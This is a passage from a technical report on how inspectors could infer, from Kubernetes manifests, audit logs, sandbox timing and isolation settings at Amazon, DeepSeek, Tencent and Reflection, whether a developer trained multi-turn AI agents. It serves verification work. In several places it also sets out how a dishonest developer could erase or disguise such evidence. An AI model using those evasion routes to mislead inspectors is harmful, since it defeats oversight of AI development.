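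The training job's permissions are more useful to an inspector. The part of Sandman that creates pods runs inside the training job, and its service account can create and delete pods in its own part of the cluster. If an inspector finds a job with many AI chips and permission to create pods, the job was probably meant to start its own sandboxes. A job that trains a model on single answers and grades them in pods would need the same permission, so the permission can help show whether a job trains a model, but not how many turns the model takes per task.

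Amazon's sandboxes run the model's code under the administrator account in ordinary containers that share the machine's kernel, so an inspector who searched only for strong isolation would have missed them. Yan and colleagues considered microVMs, which would have needed different machines or an extra layer of virtualization, and gVisor, which only partly supports the network filter they rely on. They don't claim that the sandboxes would protect against a malicious neighbour on the same machine.

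### The owner reference

Unlike these settings, an *owner reference* connects a sandbox to a particular training job. It is a field in one Kubernetes object that identifies another object as its owner. This excerpt is invented.

```
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: sbx-7f3a
  ownerReferences:
  - apiVersion: v1
    kind: Pod
    name: trainer-18
    uid: 5d0c2e71-...
```

The `uid` identifies one particular object, so a later pod also called `trainer-18` would not match. According to Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents*, an owning pod must be in the same namespace (a named division of the cluster) as the pod it owns. The field exists for cleanup. When someone deletes an owner, Kubernetes deletes its dependents by default, according to Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*.

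In Sandman, the owner is the trainer's pod. Amazon's engineers added the owner references after finding that some jobs had ended and left sandboxes running. In one stress test, 5,904 sandboxes remained when the job ended, and only Kubernetes' automatic cleanup removed them. In a separate check, Kubernetes deleted a sandbox about 11 seconds after its owner was gone.

This makes an owner reference much better evidence than a label with the same words, because Kubernetes acts on the reference but ignores the label's meaning. If the named owner doesn't exist, Kubernetes may delete the sandbox, so naming a made-up owner would put a running sandbox at risk. The reference is also unlikely to be an accident. Kubernetes sets the field automatically for pods that belong to certain kinds of object, such as Jobs and ReplicaSets, but not for pods that belong to a plain pod, so someone at Amazon presumably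 had to write code that made the trainer's pod an owner.

An inspector can conclude that the sandbox was there to serve that job, because the developer wanted it to end when the job ended. Hosting is an unlikely explanation, since no customer would want a session to vanish because the host's own training run had finished. The reference also points to the owner's manifest, which the inspector should examine next, along with the job around it. Most of Amazon's runs used 16 AI chips, eight to generate the model's actions and eight to update its weights. Two of the evaluation jobs in Yan and colleagues' list of incidents used eight chips each. The number of chips proves little by itself, because an evaluation can use as many as the developer likes, but an evaluation has no need for a program that updates weights.

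The owner reference doesn't show the number of turns, because grading pods belong to the trainer in the same way as rollout pods, and a single-answer trainer could own its scoring pods through the same field. The owner's name doesn't prove training either, because Amazon's engineers also ran evaluations through Sandman, and a developer can give an evaluation job any name.

Even a sandbox that belongs to a real trainer may have had no effect on the model. Yan and colleagues divide the 122 runs into four campaigns. The first had 32 runs with 50 weight updates each, and an update usually drew on four groups of eight rollouts. That makes 1,600 rollouts for a run and 51,200 for the campaign:

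$$32 \times 50 \times 4 \times 8 = 51{,}200$$

Sandman created 79,861 rollout pods for the campaign, so more than a third of them probably contributed to no update. Some attempts will have failed for technical reasons. The trainer also selected groups partly by how much their rewards varied, because a group with equal rewards provides no training signal, as in LEGO-RL. A developer breaks the tool-only rule if any of the multi-turn rollouts changed the model, so the pods that contributed to no update matter only if the inspector's case rests on a handful of sandboxes.

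A dishonest developer could easily remove the reference to the trainer. Sandman normally deletes its own pods, and Kubernetes deletes them only when that fails. The developer could instead write a script to delete leftover pods, or name an empty pod as the owner and have the job delete it when it finishes. A reference to a trainer is therefore strong evidence of training, but its absence is very weak evidence against it.

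An honest developer may have no owner references, because these require the trainer and the sandboxes to be in the same cluster. Amazon first used a managed service, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, and sent commands to sandboxes that another team's system created. The evidence would then have been in the service's session records. Amazon stopped using the service because at the time it offered only one sandbox size, did not accept custom task images and limited how fast sessions could start and stop. The Agent Sandbox documentation describes another such design, in which the rollout program reaches the sandboxes from outside the cluster through a load balancer.

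Timing is a further difficulty. The trainer's pod disappears after the run and takes the remaining sandboxes with it, so an inspector who arrives a week later may find neither. What may survive is the audit log, a record of the requests that people and programs have made to the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the administrator chooses how much to record:

| Setting for requests about pods | What remains after the pod is gone |
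|---|---|
| No audit policy | Nothing |
| Metadata | Who made the request, when, and what it concerned |
| Request | The same, and the body of the request, where a new pod's owner reference would be |
| RequestResponse | The same, and the cluster's reply |

The sample policy in the documentation records changes to pods at the fullest level. Yan and colleagues counted the pods in the stress test afterward from audit logs and the job's own logs, so Amazon kept audit logs of some kind. The audit policy is a configuration file, so an inspector should ask for it first. If the policy records every new pod but the log for the relevant month is empty, the developer should explain why.

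### Two weeks of production

Between 3 and 17 October, Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 runs, or about 26,000 per run. Each run used between 24 and 88 task images, so Amazon's agents practised on the same tasks repeatedly. Kimi-Dev used thousands of images to score single answers, so the number of images on a developer's disks is a poor guide to how much agent training took place.

The largest number of sandboxes running at once was 11,858, reached in a separate expansion after the 122 runs. That expansion used tiny pods, each with a tenth of a processor core, 128 MiB of memory and a 43 MB image. Amazon describes this as production use too, but the pods were not running agents that repair software, and each had one sixty-fourth of the memory that a typical repair sandbox requests. The busiest of the four campaigns had up to 1,728 rollouts under way across all its runs. An inspector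 could have seen from the resource limits in the manifests that the two figures belong to different kinds of work.

Request counts can also be misleading. The last campaign recorded 1,036,028 attempts to start a session but only 720,332 rollout pods, because some runs hit cluster faults and kept retrying. An inspector who counted each request as a rollout would have overestimated the activity by more than 40%. Some pods may also have done nothing. In an earlier trial, Sandman prepared a pool of 891 grading pods in advance, and 450 of them were never used.

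### Long waits between short commands

In sampled traces from two of the campaigns, rollout sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model to generate its next action. In a ten-minute session, that would leave between one and three minutes for everything else.

Single-answer training doesn't require such waits. In Google's tutorial, the script is complete before a sandbox is claimed, so the sandbox can run it immediately and is then no longer needed. Even a scoring job with twenty commands can run them back to back, because it has all twenty from the start. A long pause before a short command suggests that something outside the sandbox read the last result and then chose the command.

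An inspector might notice this without seeing any commands, because cluster monitoring commonly records processor use against what pods have reserved. In a separate sample of 198 pods, average use was 10.5% of the reserved amount. Such figures would be valuable because `execd` keeps no log of the requests it receives. The inspector would have to get the number and timing of the commands from the trainer's records of each rollout, or from another record outside the sandbox.

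Evaluation produces the same waits, because a model takes just as long to write a command when it isn't being trained, and the sandbox has to keep its files and processes in the meantime. Finished agents also wait. A post about running agents (Kubernetes, 2026) describes agents that sit idle until a user calls on them, and recommends pools of prepared pods so that the user doesn't have to wait another second. A programmer who stops to think between commands would also leave much the same trace.

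Sandman's optional reuse of grading pods is a less obvious source of confusion. Sandman could reuse a pod up to eight times, so the pod's record would contain bursts of commands separated by idle time, although no model was acting in it. An inspector with only a graph of processor use could easily mistake this for an agent's activity. An inspector who can see the commands could recognize grading, because each burst applies a patch and runs tests, and Sandman checks the pod's state before using it again.

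The pauses are much stronger evidence of agent training when the sandbox's owner reference also points to a trainer. Single-answer training can explain why a trainer owns a sandbox, but not why a session is full of pauses. Evaluation can explain the pauses, but an evaluation job would not normally have a program that updates weights. If the same sandboxes show both, the main alternative explanation left is that a single-answer trainer occasionally stops to test its model as an agent, which would account for a small share of the sandboxes but not for 1.24 million rollout pods.

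### Training on a test set

The 122 runs trained on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark published to measure what models can do. An inspector who recognised the images, which may have had `eval` in their names, would have had good reason to believe a developer who said the sandboxes were for testing. In Amazon's case that claim would have been false, and the developer would not have needed to rename or alter any files to make it believable.

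Yan and colleagues also tested models on tasks kept out of training. In one experiment, they trained on at most 89 tasks and tested on 112 others. They separated training tasks from test tasks in the lists that their programs read, and nothing in an image shows which list it is on.

The number of repetitions is better evidence of training than the name. In that experiment, the test consisted of eight attempts at each of the 112 tasks. In the first production campaign, each run created an average of 104 rollout pods for each of its 24 tasks. An evaluator occasionally makes a hundred attempts at one problem to measure how often a rare success occurs, but has little reason to repeat this on the same 24 tasks in 32 separate runs. Amazon specified its images by digest, so an inspector with a full log of pod creations could count the repetitions for each task regardless of the image's name.

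## DeepSeek's sandbox platform: environments assembled at the moment of creation

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, built its own sandbox platform, DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec), which usually assembles an environment from separate parts when a sandbox starts. Most of DeepSeek's sandboxes have neither the complete task image that each of Amazon's pods started from nor the manifest that Kubernetes held for each pod while it existed. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform, which has supplied all the sandboxes for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and evaluation from V3.2 to V4.1.

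DSec uses its own program instead of Kubernetes to place sandboxes on machines. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on one of its models, this avoids a central bottleneck when millions of sandboxes run at once. Without Kubernetes, the sandboxes have no manifests, labels or owner references for an inspector to collect. The closest equivalent is a request inside a Python program.

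### A request, field by field

Huang and colleagues print a minimal example. The program asks for a container, runs one command that prints "hello world", and stops the container. The request has these fields:

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `container_image` | `sphinx-9658:official`, in a private registry | Chooses the filesystem |
| `memory_limit_mb` | 4096 | Caps memory at 4 GiB |
| `cpu_cores_limit` | 4 | Caps processor use at four cores |
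| `ttl_running_stop` | 300 | Stops the container after it has been idle this long |
| `network_rules` | npm off, PyPI on | Blocks the main collection of JavaScript packages and allows the Python one |
| `init_user` | root | Runs commands as the administrator |

The image name is the best clue. Sphinx, a documentation generator, is one of the Python projects in SWE-bench, and *SWE-Replay* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified tasks with names such as `sphinx-doc_sphinx-8721`. The name in the request resembles these, so the image probably holds a repair task. As with the Django image, the name doesn't establish whether a model was being trained or tested on the task. The tag `official` doesn't fix the image's contents.

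The memory limit is no help, because Google's tutorial allowed the same amount for running a single shell script. The idle timeout is more interesting. A limit on total running time suits any kind of job, but a limit on idle time matters most for a sandbox that waits between commands, as it does while a model writes the next one. If the 300 is in seconds, a model could take up to five minutes over each command. But an idle timeout also clears away sandboxes that a crashed program has abandoned, and a careful engineer would want that for scoring jobs too. The administrator account and the access to Python packages would let a model install software as it works, though a setup script could need both. (How DSec enforces its network rules belongs to a later section.)

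The sample has no field for the sandbox's purpose or for a training job. DSec does, however, check the caller's identity and permissions before it creates anything, and its monitoring service counts running sandboxes by user and by job. As in Google's tutorial, the number of commands depends on the Python code that follows the request.

There may be no trace of these requests a week after a run unless DeepSeek logged them separately. The gateway between DeepSeek's trusted GPU servers and the sandboxes doesn't have to keep a record of each sandbox, because a sandbox's identifier shows which machine it is on. The monitoring service can rebuild its state after a restart by querying the machines again. But every request passes through the gateway, as does every command the GPU servers send, so a log kept there would be unusually complete.

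### Four backends

The caller must also choose one of four backends, which are different ways of running a sandbox.

| Backend | How it works | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Function call | Runs the submitted code in a container that is already waiting, then clears up | Programming puzzles, compiling, testing code for AI chips |
| Container | Starts a container that keeps files and running programs between commands | Software repair, general use of tools |
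| MicroVM | Starts a small Linux virtual machine with its own kernel | Security tasks, computer use |
| Full virtual machine | Starts a complete operating system, such as Android | Mobile apps, commercial operating systems, graphics |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), an earlier report from the company, presents the choice as a single parameter that a caller can change. Huang and colleagues qualify this by pointing out that the four options differ in start-up overhead, isolation and what the operating system can do, and that the caller is responsible for choosing one that fits the task. A DeepSeek engineer's choice is better evidence than gVisor in an unknown author's manifest, because the engineer had three alternatives on the same platform and a practical reason to choose between them.

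A function call fits single-answer scoring almost exactly. The request contains the type of task, some files and the code to run, and the next call can't rely on anything the last one left behind. If a training job sent all its code this way, it is more likely that the model was giving finished answers. This isn't conclusive, because a harness can also train a model over many turns with stateless calls, by putting each result into the model's next input and resubmitting any code the model still needs. A model that works through a long calculation in ten steps could easily train this way.

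Containers are weaker evidence of agent training, since Kimi-Dev used thousands of them mostly to score finished patches. On DSec, using a container for a ten-line programming puzzle would be harder to explain as scoring alone, because a function call could score the puzzle with fewer resources.

A developer may choose the microVM backend for security tasks, for computer use, or just to keep different users apart, so an inspector has to look inside the machine to tell which. Computer use, in which a model operates a browser or desktop through its graphical interface, is probably the clearest evidence of many turns among these tasks, because a model can't sensibly plan twenty mouse clicks without seeing what the first one did, whereas it can write a whole patch without seeing an error message. A virtual machine with a desktop and a program that sends screenshots to a model would be very hard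 to reconcile with single-answer training, though an evaluation could use the same machine.

The backend would be harder to identify from the servers themselves. DSec runs its function calls and containers inside larger virtual machines as an extra barrier, so nearly everything runs on a virtual machine.

### Base image, workspace and toolkits

DSec assembles the filesystem of a container in this order:

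1. The base image goes at the bottom. It provides the operating system and general software, for example Ubuntu with Python 3.10.
2. The workspace goes above it, with the repository for the task and the packages that the repository needs.
3. One or more toolkits go on top. These are programs that DeepSeek updates often, such as its own harness, DeepSeek Harness.
4. An empty layer above them all receives whatever changes during the session.

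DSec combines a sandbox's layers only when the sandbox starts. From inside the sandbox, the result looks like an ordinary image. An ordinary image has a fixed list of layers and one digest that covers them all, but no stored image holds DSec's combination and no single digest identifies it. The same workspace could therefore have different versions of a tool on different days.

DeepSeek had good practical reasons to keep toolkits in separate layers. If it had packed a toolkit into every task's image, each update to the toolkit would have meant rebuilding all those images, whereas with separate layers it rebuilds only one layer. Sandboxes also start faster. In a test with recorded tool calls, a batch of tasks took 45 minutes with separate layers and 79 minutes when each sandbox had to unpack the same files from an archive. Finding an environment in pieces is therefore almost no evidence that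 the developer wanted to hide it.

The pieces are very unevenly distributed. In one production week in early 2026, DSec used the following:

| Backend | Base images | Workspaces | Total size, with saved snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | 11,266 | 102,171 | 82.8 TB |
| MicroVM | 2 | 53,590 | 50.9 TB |

The platform also served 103 toolkits. Base images made up fewer than 7% of the base images, workspaces and toolkits together.

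Suppose an inspector asks DeepSeek for "the container images" and receives every base image from that week. For the microVMs, the inspector would get two general-purpose systems and learn nothing about 53,590 tasks. DeepSeek would have answered truthfully without deleting or renaming any files.

The containers would reveal more, because some base images probably include a task. There are far more of these images than combinations of Ubuntu, Python and Java would require, and the sample request names what looks like a repair task as its image. About a third of all sandboxes used only the base image. The other 67.8% also needed at least one workspace or toolkit, so their base images alone would be incomplete.

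When time is short, the 103 toolkits are the place to start, because a harness would be among them and one person can read them all, unlike the 155,761 workspaces. LEGO-RL also kept its harness separate from its task images, so this separation is not unique to DeepSeek.

Other developers also separate the repository from the image. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) includes instructions for an agent that prepares images for coding tasks. According to the instructions, a fresh copy of the repository will replace everything the build put in `/workspace` at test time. The agent has network access while it prepares the image, but the tests run without it. The image alone would therefore be a poor guide to the code under test and to the network access available during the tests.

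Some training tasks need very few files. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek used 50,275 tasks for search agents and 24,667 for coding agents. DeepSeek's search tasks consist mainly of a question and access to a real web search service. Even a complete collection of base images, workspaces and toolkits could therefore omit most of what the model read during such a task.

### Records that would fill the gaps

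To reconstruct what a model met, the inspector needs several records that fit together.

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Creation request, with the exact version of each layer | Which files and tools were in the sandbox |
| Task record | The problem, and how a program graded the result |
| Command log | How many commands ran, when, and with what results |
| Trainer's record of the rollout | Whether the result changed a model's weights |

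*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* treats a task as a problem, an environment and a system for checking the result. Whenever a new reinforcement learning run uses a task, DeepSeek examines the new rollouts for flaws in the task. This routine check would be hard to do without knowing which rollouts belong to which task, so DeepSeek's task records probably link each environment to the runs that used it. *SWE-Hub* (2026), which covers a system that produces coding tasks, describes a smaller record that links each image to the program that starts its tests and the format of their results. A reader could learn from it how to grade a task, but not whether anyone trained on it.

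*DeepSeek-V4* describes a permanent log for each sandbox that records every command and its result in order. Engineers could use it to trace a change or replay a whole session. Amazon's `execd` keeps no comparable log. With such a log, the inspector would see an agent's activity directly instead of having to infer it from processor use.

At DeepSeek, agents prepare many of the environments. An agent works inside a sandbox until the software runs, and DSec then saves the disk changes as a new environment. These environments may therefore lack the build scripts that were informative in the SWE-bench image. The best record of how such an environment was made is the log of the agent's session, if DeepSeek kept it.

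Building environments this way also makes agent activity harder to interpret, because an agent that spends an hour installing packages and running tests leaves much the same traces as one practising a repair. A developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that its many-turn sessions only prepared tasks for single-answer training. This would be a fifth explanation, after the four in the first section, and the inspector could test it by checking whether each session ended with a saved environment. In DeepSeek's case, it would have been incomplete even for the building work, because the company also trained its model to construct tasks, rewarding it for making them difficult and correct.

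### Thousands at once, mostly waiting

A pattern across thousands of sandboxes is harder to disguise than any single request. A typical container job on DSec creates thousands of sandboxes, and the largest jobs request up to 32,000 within a short time. In samples from one week in early 2026, the median lifetime was 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 minutes for microVMs, and about one in a hundred lasted more than three hours. About 90% of each type averaged no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested.

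For a container with four cores, as in the sample request, a program that keeps one core busy uses 25% of the capacity. To average 5%, it can run for only a fifth of the time, or about three and a half minutes out of 17.4. The remaining idle time is close to the waiting that Amazon measured, and Huang and colleagues also attribute it to the sandbox sitting idle while the model writes. A low average can also result from an engineer carelessly requesting too many cores. With 16 cores, a program that keeps one core constantly busy uses only 6% of the capacity, so gaps between commands are better evidence of waiting than a low average.

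Single-answer training explains such waits poorly, as it did at Amazon. So does hosting, since customers don't usually arrive by the thousand in the same minute for one job. Evaluation explains them well, since it causes the same bursts and waits, and DeepSeek's samples include both evaluation and training jobs.

The number of sandboxes is the main argument against the view that DeepSeek used the platform only for evaluation. One unit of DSec, with about 160 machines, starts about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. If each were an attempt at a task in SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek would be repeating the whole benchmark 6,000 times a day. Some of the sandboxes will have been for grading or building tasks, and DeepSeek has many other tests, but it is hard to think of a reason to evaluate a model that often. The volume makes it very likely that some training took place on the platform, but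 it does not show which sandboxes were used for it.

Counting repetitions, which worked well for Amazon's runs, would work badly here. Within a single DSec job, the median container image was used to start three sandboxes, and the median microVM image only one. DeepSeek has so many tasks that it seldom needs to repeat one many times in the same job. Its trainer compares several attempts at a task, so images used for only one sandbox may well have had another purpose, such as checking a new task. The inspector would have to add up repetitions across many jobs and count them by workspace, since all the microVMs share two base images.

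The published measurements also leave out function calls, which DeepSeek uses in large numbers for short tasks, so they can't show how much single-answer scoring went on alongside the long sessions. When DeepSeek's own machines are more than 80% busy, DSec sends part of the new work to rented cloud machines, and someone visiting the company's data centre would not see the sandboxes running there.

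All these figures come from DeepSeek. The Singapore newspaper Zaobao reports in *DeepSeek披露智能体训练平台 提升效率并降低失控风险* that the paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. The Chinese technology commentator AI唱反调 adds in *DeepSeek新论文摊牌DSec* that no outsider has measured the platform and that DeepSeek has not open-sourced it. The inspector would therefore need DeepSeek's help to recognise the programs that run commands in its sandboxes.

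### Moving the harness out of the GPU job

The weekly counts and lifetimes date from before a change in where DeepSeek runs its harness. In the earlier design, the harness ran inside the GPU job, next to the model and the training software, and sent commands to the sandbox. DeepSeek's scheduler routinely interrupts GPU jobs to free the chips for other work. Each interruption ended the harness but left the sandbox running, so the two were out of sync on how far the rollout had got. When the job restarted, DeepSeek used the command log to resynchronize them. The harness received the recorded results of commands the sandbox had already completed, so those commands didn't run twice. Repeating a command that adds a line to a file, for example, would have added the line again.

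With V4.1, DeepSeek moved the harness out of the GPU job and onto DSec, where two containers handle each rollout. The *agent sandbox* holds the harness and its tools. The *worker container* manages the agent sandbox, converts the record of the rollout into a common format, and communicates with the trainer. Both containers keep their state when the scheduler interrupts the GPU job, and the job can later reconnect and continue.

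This makes much more of the training visible in the sandbox. Files from the earlier design could show a repository and a way to send commands, but the harness was elsewhere. Now the agent sandbox has to contain a harness. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports training with several versions of Claude Code, as well as OpenCode, Pi and DeepSeek Harness. An engineer might leave one coding assistant in a container, but would have no reason to put several versions of it in thousands of containers. An evaluator might do so to compare the versions, and DeepSeek did test its model with different harnesses.

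The worker container is more important because, if its code sends finished rollouts to a trainer, it directly links a sandbox to a change in the weights. An evaluation could use the same worker but send the results to a table of scores, so an inspector should also read the worker's settings and, if possible, a record of what it sent and where. DSec also reports to the reinforcement learning software when an agent crashes its environment, and DeepSeek counts the rollout as a failure. An evaluator would count it as a failure too, but would have no reason to report it to a trainer.

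During a run, the two containers together hold the complete state of the rollout. An inspector with copies of both could see how far the model had got and what it had done, without access to the GPU job, but would have to arrive in time or find saved copies.

Interruptions also link sandboxes to GPU jobs. When the scheduler interrupts a GPU job, the training software has DSec pause all the job's sandboxes. DSec freezes the programs in a container and moves much of their memory to disk. For a microVM, it saves the memory and machine state as a snapshot and shuts the machine down. The next command resumes either one. If 5,000 sandboxes pause moments after a GPU job stops and resume when it returns, they almost certainly depended on that job. The times would be enough to show this, even if DeepSeek withheld the commands. To send the pause requests, the software also needs some list of which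 sandboxes belong to which job, and that list would link them as owner references do in Kubernetes. As with an owner reference, though, the linked job could be an evaluation rather than training.

The change may also have made inspection harder. DeepSeek no longer needs the command log to recover from interruptions, so it has less reason to keep one, and a missing log would look less suspicious than before. A dishonest developer could also choose the earlier design, with the harness inside the GPU job. DeepSeek trained its models that way before V4.1, although this made recovery after every interruption more complicated. Sandbox files without worker containers are therefore only weak evidence that a developer has not trained agents.

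## gVisor at Tencent, microVMs at Reflection and Moonshot: isolation settings and saved machine states

DeepSeek's engineers choose a backend whenever they request a sandbox. On Kubernetes, the same choice is usually one line in the pod's manifest, the `runtimeClassName` from the first section, which an inspector can find in seconds. The companies that have explained their choices mostly cite the machines they use and the software their tasks need, although heavy isolation can make a sandbox look like a place for something dangerous.

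### How gVisor and a microVM contain a program

Both gVisor and a microVM put a second kernel between the code and the machine's kernel. gVisor's kernel is a normal program that imitates Linux. It handles most system calls (a program's requests to, say, open a file or a network connection) itself and makes only a limited range of requests to the machine's kernel, so an attacker has fewer flaws to exploit. A microVM contains a complete Linux kernel, and the processor's virtualization features stop the code inside from reading the rest of the machine's memory.

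gVisor's weakness is that it imitates Linux, so its developers have to reproduce hundreds of system calls one by one, including some with quirks that programs depend on. A microVM runs real Linux, so nearly all software works in it, but the host machine must give it access to virtualization features.

In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) explain why their company, the Chinese technology group Tencent, uses gVisor by default. gVisor can run inside the regular virtual machines that cloud providers rent out. They say microVMs need bare-metal hosts (whole physical machines), which makes them much more expensive. gVisor also fits Tencent's existing Docker and Kubernetes software, works better with GPUs, and doesn't require engineers to maintain a separate kernel for every sandbox.

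MicroVMs do not always need bare-metal servers. AgentENV, the microVM platform behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, normally requires `/dev/kvm`, the Linux interface to the virtualization features, but kvcache-ai's *AgentENV* documentation describes an alternative for servers without it. Some clouds also allow one virtual machine to run inside another, though this adds the layer that Amazon's engineers wanted to avoid.

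An isolation setting can therefore reveal something about a developer's machines and budget, but very little about what runs in the sandbox. Amazon trained agents in ordinary containers, Moonshot trained them in microVMs, and Tencent trains them behind gVisor, which Google's tutorial used to score single answers instead. A developer can also change the setting without changing much else. For example, Agent Sandbox's *Firecracker Sandbox* runs a command server like the one in the gVisor examples, on the same port, in a microVM that starts in about an eighth of a second.

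### Tencent's 74,379 comparisons

Tencent starts millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for agentic reinforcement learning. If gVisor imitates Linux badly, a correct repair can fail its tests and earn no reward, and the model learns to avoid good work. To find out how often this happened, Tencent's engineers took 74,379 tasks from ten datasets and ran each in an ordinary container and in gVisor. These were the shares that passed:

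| Dataset | Tasks | Ordinary containers | gVisor before repairs | gVisor after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% |
| Six benchmarks together | 5,046 | 87.77% | 88.49% | 88.82% |
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

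After the repairs, gVisor led by 0.13 percentage points, or about 97 tasks. It is unlikely to run Linux software better than Linux does, so the lead is probably noise from tests that pass or fail by chance. For example, one test of Jekyll, a website generator, fails about a third of the time in any environment because its result depends on the random order in which the tests run. Multi-SWE-RL accounts for more than half of all the failures on ordinary containers. According to Tan and colleagues, scores on that dataset were low because Tencent was still adapting its own evaluation software to it.

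The comparison shows that gVisor is good enough for this work, but the list of datasets is more useful to an inspector. The four named collections supply 93% of the tasks, and their creators offer them for training. A company that only tested models would have little use for 69,333 training tasks. The list doesn't show how many turns a model took, since Moonshot used SWE-Gym to train Kimi-Dev on single answers. Terminal-Bench 2, one of the six benchmarks, consists of jobs that a model carries out in a terminal, which points to many turns but also to evaluation.

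Probably no model attempted the tasks in these comparisons. Every task in SWE-bench Verified passed on ordinary containers, so Tencent presumably ran the known correct solutions. An inspector who found these runs in an audit log would see nearly 150,000 sandboxes containing repair tasks, and could easily mistake a compatibility test for a training run. Tencent also had AI coding agents study the logs and source code of thousands of tasks that behaved differently in the two environments. This work did involve agents, but it need not have changed any model's weights.

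### Repairs to the terminal

Tencent's repairs to gVisor are better evidence of many turns than its choice of gVisor. One repair addressed the processor use of `tmux`, a program that keeps terminal sessions open so that a user or a harness can return to them. Each of Tencent's agent containers ran `tmux`, which, when idle, used 96.6% of a processor core under gVisor and almost none in an ordinary container.

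The fault was in gVisor's version of `poll`, a system call that programs use to check which of their open files and connections need attention. For each one, the program lists the events to check for in one field, and the kernel writes the results in another. Linux leaves the program's field unchanged, but gVisor added two flags to it. As a result, a library that `tmux` relies on failed to remove connections that had already closed. Every later `poll` call immediately returned an error about them, and `tmux` called it again in an endless loop. After the fix, `tmux`'s processor use fell to zero.

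Tencent's engineers also repaired gVisor's pseudo-terminals, which are software stand-ins for a keyboard and screen. Before the repairs, the key combinations that interrupt a program still worked after the program had switched them off. When a terminal closed, gVisor didn't notify the programs running in it. Some commands for clearing a terminal's input or output were missing or cleared the wrong one.

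A program that scores finished answers doesn't need a terminal, because it can start a script, wait for it to end and read the result. Engineers who spend weeks on terminal details have interactive sessions to support, and Tencent's engineers listed "terminal-based agents" among the programs that one repair would help. But the `tmux` fault was found on Tencent's evaluation cluster, and human programmers use `tmux` every day. Repairs like these are therefore evidence of interactive use, but hardly any evidence that agents were trained.

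Repairs to gVisor are also unusually hard to hide. gVisor is open source, and Tencent contributed more than ten repairs to its public code, where an inspector can read them without Tencent's permission. A secretive developer could keep its repairs in a private copy, but would then have to merge them into every new release. Finding Tencent's repairs in another developer's copy of gVisor would prove nothing, because recent versions include them.

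### Reflection's tasks with several containers

Reflection, an AI company that publishes its model weights, found the same weakness in gVisor and moved some of its tasks to microVMs. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Beam, a model for coding and agentic work. The main reinforcement learning campaign lasted about four weeks, used roughly 10,500 GPUs and produced over 100 million rollouts. The sandboxes ran on more than 20 Kubernetes clusters, and at first gVisor isolated every sandbox.

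As Reflection added more complicated tasks, a growing number ran into gaps and subtle bugs in gVisor's imitation of Linux. Reflection moved those tasks to Kata Containers, which lets Kubernetes start a pod inside a microVM, and used Cloud Hypervisor to run the virtual machine. It describes this setup as nearly a drop-in replacement. An inspector with a folder of Reflection's manifests would learn more from comparing tasks than from either setting alone, since the tasks with the Kata setting would be the ones that needed more of Linux than gVisor could provide. Reflection also moved important public benchmarks, so the setting doesn't show whether a task was used for training or evaluation.

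Many of the awkward tasks used several containers. Developers often describe such a group in a Compose file, named after the Docker tool that reads it. This one is invented:

```
services:
  main:
    image: registry.example/tasks/shop-0212
    command: sleep infinity
  database:
    image: postgres:16
  mailbox:
    image: registry.example/tools/mailbox
```

Here the model might have to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. Its commands run in `main`, where `sleep infinity` keeps the container running until a harness sends a command. The model can query the database and read the complaints in the mailbox, but it can't stop the database and mailbox containers or edit their files. Reflection uses this division, with one container for tool calls and others for services that the agent may use but should not modify directly.

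A task like this implies that someone expected the contents of `main` to interact with live services and perhaps tamper with them. The same setup could also be used to score single answers, since programmers routinely test finished code against a real database. The mailbox would be harder to explain that way, because a model that writes one finished answer can't read the complaints first. The developer could copy them into the prompt, but then the task wouldn't need a mailbox. Supporting services that mainly provide information are therefore the best sign of multi-turn work.

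The pod's main image would show none of this. For multi-container tasks, it contains Docker and some tools. Reflection attaches the other images read-only through the pod's storage settings, along with their start-up commands and accounts, which avoids downloading the same images again inside every short-lived sandbox. An inspector therefore needs the manifest and the attached images. Finding Docker in the main image doesn't mean the agent could use it, because the harness may be the only program that uses it.

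### One service for training, tests and data

Reflection's sandbox service uses the same interface for reinforcement learning, evaluations and generating synthetic data, which here means examples that models produce for later training. These examples can include transcripts of agents at work, like those used to train Kimi-Dev to act, so generating synthetic data may also be part of agent training.

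Reflection often runs pods for different uses on different clusters, though the pods may look identical. A program called the placement gateway receives every request and decides which clusters may take it, based on the request's type, its priority and information about the task. Training, evaluations, checks of tasks from outside vendors and the most important jobs can each go to a different set of clusters. If the gateway's policy reserves certain clusters for training, a pod in one of them was probably for training, whatever the pod's own files contain.

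A dishonest developer could label a training request as an evaluation, which would send it to the evaluation clusters. Those clusters may have too little capacity for a training run. The developer could add machines to them, but an inspector might then wonder why the evaluations need so many. The gateway stores no history, so an inspector would need copies of the policy and any logs that the clusters keep.

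The gateway also receives a key derived from the image and the task. It uses this key to send repeated attempts at the same task to the same clusters, where parts of the image may still be on disk. If someone logged the keys, an inspector could count the attempts at each task, as in Amazon's runs.

Outside vendors are another source of evidence, and the developer doesn't control their records. Reflection gives vendors base images to build tasks on, so they have copies of the tasks they sold and perhaps contracts that state what the tasks were for.

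### Pausing and resuming at Moonshot

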